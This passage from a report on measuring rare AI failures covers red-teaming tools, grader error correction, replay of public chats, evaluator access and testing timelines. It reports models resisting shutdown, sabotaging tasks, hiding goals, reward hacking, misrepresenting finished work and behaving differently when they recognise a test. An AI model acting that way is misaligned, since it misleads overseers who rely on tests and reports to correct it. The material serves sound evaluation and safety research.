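*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), from Transluce, is a much larger collection of more than 175,000 transcripts from six recent open models, grouped into over 1,300 patterns of behaviour. One search method used access to the model's internals to gradually adapt prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and another generated and tested large numbers of prompts without that access. Some of the results are harmless, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about ethics in Russian, but others are dangerous.

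Searches of this kind also find mistakes in the grader. An early version of the self-harm grader counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful, and the search exploited the error. Human reviewers checked what the search found, and the researchers revised the grading instructions until the grader's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'. The final grader, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under study, so it could share some of that model's blind spots.

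After finding a pattern, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many more replies to estimate its rate. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them. These failures are therefore rare mainly because few people send the prompts that cause them. Once the search finds such a prompt, a few hundred ordinary samples from it usually reproduce the failure.

### Generating whole scenarios

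Many agent failures take more than one prompt to set up. In Anthropic's Petri, a language model works from a short written instruction, playing the user and simulating the tools in a conversation with the target model. A second model then scores the transcript. Because the tools are simulated, a tester can investigate many suspected failures without building an environment for each.

Bloom, another Anthropic tool, tests for one behaviour at a time. It takes a description of the behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs them with the target model and grades the results. Anthropic used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours: going along with a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage over a long task when told to, resisting shutdown or replacement, and favouring themselves when judging. Designing and generating the four tests took only a few days.

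Bloom reports an elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour being tested. A model writes the scenarios to provoke that behaviour, so the rate can help compare models but doesn't estimate how often users will see it. Anthropic gave a similar warning about an earlier audit that included OpenAI's models, saying that the scores depended heavily on which behaviours came up in a "fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts".

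### How often users will meet the failure

Eshra and colleagues object that automated red-teaming shows where and how a model fails but not how likely the failure is. A developer may not mind this when the failure is helping someone with a weapon. But no company can fix 1,300 failure patterns at once, and ranking them by severity alone could put a failure that one user encounters in a decade ahead of one that thousands encounter every day.

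Using natural prompts answers part of this objection. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries instead of exact wordings. The categories should be general enough to appear in real use but specific enough to cause violations reliably. A tester could then count how often a category appears in existing traffic. If one conversation in 50,000 belongs to the category and the model fails on 2% of those, the category alone produces a failure in one of every 2.5 million conversations. The total failure rate is at least that high, since other categories can only add to it.

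A search that finds no failures, however, gives no upper bound on the failure rate. If PDPS ends with 64 harmless replies, the rule of three can't be applied to those 64, because the program selected them, or to the original 1,024, because it never finished most of them. When an investigator finds no failures, the model may be safe or the investigator may have searched badly.

Testers can learn something about the second possibility by planting a failure and seeing whether the search finds it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a test on a model trained to have a hidden goal. An investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools identified the goal 13% of the time. When it failed, it had often become fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

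Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and that a search would find such a goal 42% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls only to 37%. If a single investigator searches and finds nothing, it falls only to 47%. Both figures assume that a real hidden goal would be as easy to find as the one the researchers planted.

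## Whether a rate measured in testing holds in use

A search for failures succeeds if it finds a real one, however strange the prompt that triggered it. An estimated failure rate is useful only if failures occur about as often in use as they did in testing. Some reasons they might not are specific to one method, such as a proposal model that misses certain failures or a trend line that bends. Others affect every method that produces a rate: users word their requests differently from the test prompts, graders make mistakes, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

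### The same request in other words

For their forecast, Angell and colleagues used 25 rewordings of each harmful request, which Grok-3 wrote as ordinary paraphrases, not jailbreaks. Even so, the rewordings show how much the probability of a harmful reply depends on phrasing. One of the original requests asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The table gives each model's estimated probability of a harmful reply to that wording and to the rewording with the highest estimate for that model.

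| Target model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 710 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 in 7 |

The estimate of zero for Qwen means only that the importance-sampling run contained no harmful reply. Plain sampling can check only the high estimates. Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain samples for each of 100 requests, first with the original wording and then with the worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

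Some of this increase may come from changes in meaning. The researchers describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent to the originals, but a few are milder. In one original, the user wants to dispute a card charge because it is the only way to trick a shop into giving a refund. In the paraphrase, the user doesn't mention a trick and asks for help proceeding legally.

The probability of failure on one wording is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for the request as a whole. An average over many real prompts is more reliable. Suppose people make a certain request in 1,000 equally common wordings, ten of which get a harmful reply 10% of the time while the rest never do. The true rate is 0.1%. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and samples 100,000 replies to it has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and a 1% chance of measuring a rate of about 10%. An evaluator who draws 100,000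 of these requests at random from real traffic and samples one reply to each can expect about 100 failures and a relative error of about 10%. With one reply per randomly drawn prompt, the standard error for a given sample size depends only on the average rate, not on how the failures are spread across wordings.

The average rate stays accurate only while people keep asking in much the same ways. Williams and colleagues found that the change in prompts from one ChatGPT model to the next added little error to their forecasts. When they replayed much older prompts, from public chats in 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The forecasts were noticeably less accurate, but the difference is far smaller than the changes of several orders of magnitude that can occur in the failure rate for a single request. These results also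 concern fairly common failures. If a failure depends on one phrasing that hardly anyone uses, its rate could rise a thousandfold once someone posts that phrasing online.

### More false alarms than failures

Suppose a model fails once in a million outputs, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. A million outputs then yield about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure. The measured failure rate is about 0.1%, about a thousand times the true rate.

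Such a grader would look excellent on most benchmarks. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) scores detectors as if 8% of cases were harmful, a share based on studies of real user queries. If the grader in the example also catches 90% of failures, nearly 99% of its flags would be correct at that share. If only one case in a million were a failure, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* calls ignoring this effect the base-rate fallacy.

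Statisticians have a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model graders. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

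and solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

The tester estimates s and f from outputs that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which outputs to label so that the interval is narrower.

For rare failures, the correction subtracts two almost equal numbers. In the example, the measured rate m is 0.0010009 and the false-alarm rate f is 0.001. The number of false alarms in a million outputs typically varies by about 32 from one run to the next, which is enough to hide a single real failure. Even with unlimited test outputs, the tester would have to know f to within about 0.000001, which takes about a billion outputs known to be harmless.

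With too few labels, the correction can produce a negative rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the grader's error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close. A tester can reuse the same s and f for a second model only if the grader makes mistakes equally often on both. If a new model's writing style raised f from 1.0 to 1.1 per thousand, that alone would add 100 false alarms per million outputs.

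*Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether the rate is below a chosen limit, rather than estimating the rate. It first converts the limit into a share of flagged outputs. The same difficulty arises, because for a limit of one in a million, the test would have to distinguish a flagged share of 0.10009% from one of 0.1%.

A second check of the flagged outputs works much better at low rates. A person, or a slower and stricter grader, rereads only the 1,001 flagged outputs, which takes one person about 33 hours at two minutes each. If a second grader also had a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, it would leave about one false alarm alongside the one real failure. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because some outputs are hard to judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that experts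 reviewing false alarms from a language-model grader typically found borderline material and only rarely something plainly harmless.

Missed failures distort a low rate much less than false alarms do, but they are harder to correct. If the grader misses half of all failures, the measured rate is half the true rate. But finding a missed failure requires reading outputs that the grader passed as harmless. With that grader and a true rate of one in a million, someone would have to read about 6 million of these outputs to have a 95% chance of finding a missed failure.

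The tester can measure s on failures collected in other ways, such as by red-teaming, but those may be easier to spot than the ones that occur in use. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader for agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a grader like this flags nothing, reweighting its verdicts can't recover the true rate, because the corrected estimate is still zero.

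If s, the share of failures that the monitor catches, is known, testing still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. After n outputs with no flags, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/(s × n). For OpenAI's 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the bound would rise from one in 18,000 to about one in 3,600 if the monitor caught only a fifth of the cases. But it is hard to justify any value of s for a failure that nobody has seen yet. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that its grader doesn't detect.

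In the earlier importance-sampling example, one harmless reply wrongly flagged as a failure added forty times the true rate to the estimate. It made up about 98% of the total, far more than the 250 real failures combined. A second check should therefore start with the flagged replies that have the largest weights. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* uses a similar safeguard, a diagnostic that identifies estimates dominated by a few heavily weighted positives.

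These diagnostics do not reveal a missed failure that has a large weight. A likely example is a reply that refuses and then helps. A steered proposal model seldom writes such replies, and a careless grader may mistake one for an ordinary refusal.

### Tests that look like tests

Better wording and grading do not help if the model acts differently in tests. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. They gave a separate GPT-5.2 detector one complete conversation at a time and asked it whether the conversation came from real traffic or an evaluation. Two other monitors read GPT-5.2's private reasoning from those conversations. One looked for statements that GPT-5.2 was in an alignment test, and the other looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how overseers or graders would judge it.

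| Source of the conversation | Detector says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

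The detector's figure was between 98.9% and 100% on every conventional test in the study, including three not in the table. The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was usually trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

The detector's figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognize conventional tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. The figures from its reasoning are more relevant to that question, and they vary widely between tests. Nearly all of the 26.8% comes from one large test in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning.

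If recognition does change behaviour, drawing more samples can't repair the estimate. Let r_use be the failure rate in real use and r_test the rate in a test that the model recognises. The mean squared error of an estimate from n independent samples is

(r_test − r_use)² + r_test(1 − r_test)/n

A larger test reduces sampling error, but not the difference between the failure rate in testing and the rate in use. Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 replies in use but once in 100,000 in the test. A million test samples would contain about ten failures, and 100 million would contain about 1,000. The larger test gives a much narrower confidence interval, but the interval is centred on a rate ten times too low. Importance sampling and splitting would estimate the same wrong rate with fewer samples.

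Replay largely avoids this problem because its prompts come from real users, but it seldom includes the rare situations in which many of the most serious failures would happen. Testers have to invent such situations, and an invented opportunity for sabotage is much easier to recognise as a test than a question about a tax return.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warns that a system able to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless during evaluations and act differently in use. The evidence that today's models do this is mixed.

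The clearest evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that edit the model's reasoning. In one, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about a test from the reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Both effects were partial. The speaker suggests that the model may weigh many considerations at once, or may still recognise the test without the remarks. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites further experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

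Comparisons without such an intervention are harder to interpret. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. Suspicion may have made the models more careful, or an obvious hazard may have prompted both suspicion and caution. *SayDo* concludes that recognizing a test doesn't seem to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model suspected a simulated test and considered refusing, but poured after deciding that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

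*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests, keeping each request the same while describing the situation in four alternative ways. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests under the original framing. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If the models were careful because they believed they were being tested, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Perhaps adding any emphasis on consequences makes a model more cautious.

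Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant change. A simple keyword grader found just one, so the result also depended on the choice of grader. Describing a request as hypothetical made a few models more willing to help, and Qwen2-7B's compliance rose by 30 percentage points. If such a model took a test for a hypothetical exercise, the test would overstate its failure rate rather than understate it.

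These results don't rule out a hidden effect, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signals hardly predicted which outputs would show one. When researchers compare outputs that mention a test with outputs that don't, the model may therefore have recognised the test in both groups. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's improvement over its predecessor was about as large in tasks where neither model mentioned a test.

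The internal signals that seem to distinguish tests from real use may partly reflect the format of the prompt. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated a benchmark's format from its purpose, the best open model distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of only 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Several other models did no better than chance. This is somewhat reassuring about scheming, but a model that reacts only to format can still behave differently on benchmark-style prompts.

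Telling a model that a test is real use doesn't reliably solve the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model with a marker behaviour that becomes more common when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. Adding realistic detail may not be enough either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked.

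Recognising a test clearly can change a model's behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect vary between models, so no single correction factor would work. An evaluator can check one model by comparing its failure rates on replayed and invented prompts about the same subject, though only for failures common enough to count. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because tests came up so often in the model's reasoning that the results would have been unreliable.

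### Forecasts that live traffic could prove wrong

The direct way to test whether an estimated rate holds in use is to publish it before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Williams and colleagues came closest to this with GPT-5.4, but the forecasts they filed before its release are weak evidence. Those forecasts were more accurate than the benchmark of difficult prompts in seven of nine categories (p = 0.13) and than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64). The stronger results came from a second set of forecasts, filed after release.

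The failures were also fairly common. The rarest of the 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4 was reasoning that mentions being tested, at 2.2 per 100,000 replies against a forecast of 2.7. The rarest kind of disallowed content was unsafe help with self-harm, at 3.7 per 100,000 against a forecast of 5.5. The retrospective forecasts included a somewhat rarer failure, extremist content from GPT-5.2, at 0.8 per 100,000, or one or two cases in the sample. Researchers have mostly checked importance sampling and extrapolation against further sampling in the laboratory, which can't show whether a rate will hold for real users.

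A more demanding test would use failures that occur about once in a million replies. Before release, the developer would publish forecasts from several methods, with the definition of each failure and the grading instructions. Methods that estimate per-prompt probabilities would have to average them over a sample of real prompts. After release, 10 million randomly chosen replies would contain about ten failures if a forecast of one in a million was right, and about 100 if the true rate was ten times higher.

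Collecting that many replies is expensive before release but easy afterwards. At 3 billion replies a day, ChatGPT produces 10 million in about five minutes. If each is 500 tokens long, running a grader on them at Claude Opus 5.5's input price would cost about $20,000. If the grader wrongly flagged one reply in 1,000, about 10,000 false alarms would need a second check. People who had no part in the forecasts should also read a sample of the unflagged replies, because the same grader could miss the same failures before and after release.

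## What access each method needs and who has it

Only the developer can compare a forecast with live traffic. Most methods that greatly reduce the number of samples needed also require something developers don't share, at least for closed commercial models. Outside evaluators can often do little more than paying customers, who can send prompts and read replies.

### Kinds of access

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads replies. A service may also let the tester control sampling settings such as the temperature, see the probability of each token, or write the opening words of a reply for the model to continue. These options can differ between models on the same service.

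White-box access adds the weights and activations. Anyone with the weights can build a less safe variant of the model, for instance by steering it away from refusals. A developer could also give others access to such a variant without releasing any weights. Records of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and of real users' conversations, are also useful.

A tester can have some of these without the others. Someone who downloads an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B has everything except the user conversations. A developer can show an evaluator its model's reasoning while keeping the weights private.

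For each method, the table gives the least access it needs and its largest saving over plain sampling in tests. The savings were measured on different tasks and in different ways, so only their rough sizes can be compared.

| Method | Least access needed | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, Petri, Bloom | Prompts and replies | None |
| Reweighting question templates (Kim and colleagues) | Prompts and replies | 156-fold, usually under 18-fold |
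| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and replies | Under 27-fold |
| Replay (Williams and colleagues) | Real conversations, plus reasoning for some categories | None |
| Rewriting endings (Dorman and colleagues) | Starting the model's reply | No single figure |
| Weighted ensemble | Starting the reply, plus activations for the best version | About 2-fold |
| Forecasting the riskiest prompt (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many replies per prompt | No single figure |
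| Prompt search with the propensity bound | Token probabilities | Gives no rate |
| Amplifying what training changed (Aranguri and McGrath) | Token scores from before and after training | Gives no rate |
| PDPS (Hajra and colleagues) | Activations | 3- to 12-fold in time, gives no rate |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores from the target and a less safe variant | 30-fold, for ranking prompts |
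| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | 10- to 20-fold |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | 950-fold in computing time |
| QLD and GA-AMLS | Weights and activations | No single figure |
| Cumulant propagation (Wu and colleagues) | Weights | About 1,000-fold, on random networks |

Most of the largest savings require access to the model's weights. The main exception is the 156-fold saving on Gemini, which Kim and colleagues achieved using only questions and answers. Both that method and RARETRAP avoid the need for weights by using artificial prompts, so their estimates don't apply directly to real users.

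### What an outsider can't do

Importance sampling weights replies from a different model using the target model's probability for each reply. To compute these weights, the tester must be able to submit a finished text and get the target's probability for every token in it. A service that reports probabilities only for its own replies is not enough.

With that one feature, an outsider might not need the weights. Angell and colleagues build their less safe model by steering, but they list prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to make one. A tester could add an instruction to the harmful request c that makes the target more likely to comply, giving a longer prompt c′. The weight of a reply x would then be

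w(x) = P(x | c) / P(x | c′)

The same service could supply both probabilities, but the weights might be too uneven to give a useful estimate, because an added instruction can change the wording of the whole reply.

Hidden reasoning creates a further problem. If r is the reasoning the model writes before its visible answer x, the probability of the answer is

P(x) = Σ_r P(r) × P(x | r)

The probability of a visible answer x is a sum over every line of reasoning r the model could have followed. Token probabilities for the answer give only P(x | r) for the one r the model wrote. A tester who can't see or score the reasoning also can't treat the reasoning and answer as one long output. Splitting requires the reasoning too. If a tester copies a half-written answer without the reasoning behind it, the model has to continue from a state it might never reach by itself.

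Outsiders also can't always tell whether they are sampling the model alone, because a commercial service may add a system prompt or block some replies with a filter. Suppose a model writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and a filter catches 99% of them. The tester then sees one failure in a million and needs 3 million samples to detect it, instead of 30,000. That rate is correct for users of this service, but it is too low for a company that plans to run the same model without the filter, and it doesn't show whether the model itself has become safer. If the provider changes the filter halfway through a test, the result combines two failure rates and isn't accurate for either version.

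Sampling settings matter even for methods that use only replies. Eshra and colleagues specify greedy decoding throughout, so each prompt has one fixed reply and either passes a threshold or doesn't. On a service that always samples at random, the same prompt might pass once and fail the next. The estimate would then mix the chance of drawing a bad prompt with the chance of drawing a bad reply.

Rate limits restrict how quickly a tester can collect samples. At 1,000 replies a minute, the 3 million replies needed to detect a one-in-a-million failure take about two days, and the 100 million needed to estimate its rate within 10% take ten weeks. At 50 replies a minute, the 3 million take six weeks. A provider may also suspend an account that sends the same request for poison instructions 10,000 times, unless the tester has arranged an exemption.

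### Replaying public conversations

Replay needs conversations that resemble current use, but no access to the model's internals. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations are suitable. Sheahan and Carroll, two of the OpenAI researchers behind the replay study, used WildChat, a set of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's makers gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed.

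OpenAI published the results in two versions. Williams and colleagues' version covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Sheahan and Carroll's also includes GPT-5 and the older o3, so some figures differ between the two. In both, each model wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, and the researchers compared the failure rates in these replies with those in real ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, researchers can use 100,000 replies to detect failures as rare as about one in 33,000.

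Forecasts from WildChat, which is public, were off by an average factor of 2.44, and forecasts from recent private traffic by 1.75. If a behaviour's true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 4 or 24 from WildChat and about 6 or 18 from the private traffic. WildChat is therefore good enough to tell common failures from rare ones. It is much less useful for choosing between models, because forecasts based on it were right about which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. In the five-model version, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11.

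WildChat prompts also revealed a failure that didn't exist when people wrote them. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on these prompts and in its real traffic.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's raw reasoning, so the researchers repeated the test with a grader that saw only the replies and tool calls. For the misaligned behaviours, where the grader normally sees the reasoning, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 in the three-model version, which was not a statistically significant difference. With five models it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it was about three times larger. This makes sense because a grader needs to know what the model believed to judge whether it hid a doubt.

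The forecasts were much worse for behaviour typical of agents. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their 19 categories in this group, including misrepresenting finished work and lying about tools, and report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across the eight misaligned behaviours, because those eight include all six agent-like categories. Sheahan and Carroll call the 37-fold figure "raw", so it may leave out the smoothing that Williams and colleagues use to keep ratios finite when a category has no observed failures. A separate score that allows for sampling noise also showed significantly larger errors, so the forecasts probably are worse for these categories, even if not 37 times worse. About two-thirds of the sampled chats have at most two user messages, 3% consist of nothing but a greeting, and little in the sample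 resembles an hour of work on someone's codebase.

The company was testing its own models, under better conditions than an outsider would have. The replayed replies passed through the same safety systems as the live product, and the grader saw every tool call. WildChat also consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. Only those other companies can check this, because it requires their private traffic.

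### Agreement with a very different test

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without being given a list of categories. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published comparison based on Anthropic's Petri. The two comparisons ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

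This is surprising, because Petri is designed to provoke deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare, serious failures. They don't know which explanation is correct.

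The two tests may also agree simply because newer models do better on both, in which case ordering the models by release date would produce much of the agreement. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since replacing it with o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs. However, o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share any bias the original judge has towards OpenAI models.

### Why outsiders want more, and why developers refuse

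In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that auditors who have a model's weights can mount stronger attacks, study its internal workings and fine-tune it to see what it can do. They also wanted auditors to have information about how the developer trains, tests and deploys the model. To reduce the risk of leaks, they proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

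The Hugging Face incident strengthened the argument. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company developing it long before release, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring, which outsiders cannot test by sending prompts.

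Developers have reasons to refuse access. Stolen weights can't be recalled, and a variant with its refusals removed would be useful to the people the refusals are meant to stop. User conversations are private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adds that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is the hardest reason to separate from self-interest, because a developer can use it to withhold embarrassing evidence. But the concern can be legitimate, since a full account of how a company trains its models would help its competitors.

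Access had already grown somewhat before 2026. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it unpublished internal documents and written answers, and let it interview key employees.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised much more access. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

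Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. METR's access, which began in October, was closer to what had been pledged. The table shows what access evaluators had obtained or agreed on by late November.

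| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware and roughly the access of a risk assessment team | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training data | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm anything based only on talks with staff |
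| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Not comparable, as the work is at an early stage |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

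The details for Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redactions can matter, although it concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research rather than rare failures. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where the evidence would help them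 most. They know that evidence was redacted because METR had negotiated the right to disclose this.

OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has agreed with Transluce that a broader assessment should follow in early 2027.

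Even the deepest of these arrangements has gaps for studying rare failures. At Anthropic, METR has no access to customer data or model architecture, so it can't replay private conversations and would struggle to use any method that traces computation through the network. METR's access at OpenAI is more promising in one respect, because a large training run produces an enormous number of transcripts that can be searched for rare misbehaviour without sampling from the model again. However, the rate of misbehaviour in training may differ from the rate in use.

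A company could also let outsiders measure a failure rate without showing them any conversations. It would run the evaluator's grader on its own traffic and return only the number of replies checked and the number flagged. OpenAI already publishes such totals from its own graders. The evaluator would still need a way to confirm that the company had drawn the sample at random, and someone with access to the flagged replies would have to remove the false positives.

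## What can be tested before release and what is left to later monitoring

Deeper access to a model doesn't give evaluators more time to test it. Outside testers of new models have typically had between a few days and three weeks, and tests of agents usually consist of a few hundred runs. It is unclear whether testing on that scale can detect failures at the rates that matter. If the rarest failures will appear only once people use the model, early use should be limited and closely watched.

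### Days of testing and hundreds of runs

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 gathered the entries and miclchen only spot-checked them, so individual figures may be wrong. The table shows some of the entries from 2025 and 2026. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

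| Model | Evaluator | Published testing period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
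| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. More time lets testers detect rarer failures, but the lowest rate they can detect falls only in proportion to the time. If an agent run takes six hours and a tester can do 50 runs at once, three days allow 600 runs. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate. Twenty business days, or four weeks, allow 5,600 runs and, if none fails, a bound of about 0.05%, which is still more than 500 times one in a million.

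Short deadlines probably do more damage by limiting which experiments a tester can design. Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before its release. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned being tested, so Apollo expected to learn little "without substantial further experiments", according to the system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo expected those experiments to take a long time to develop and gave no formal assessment.

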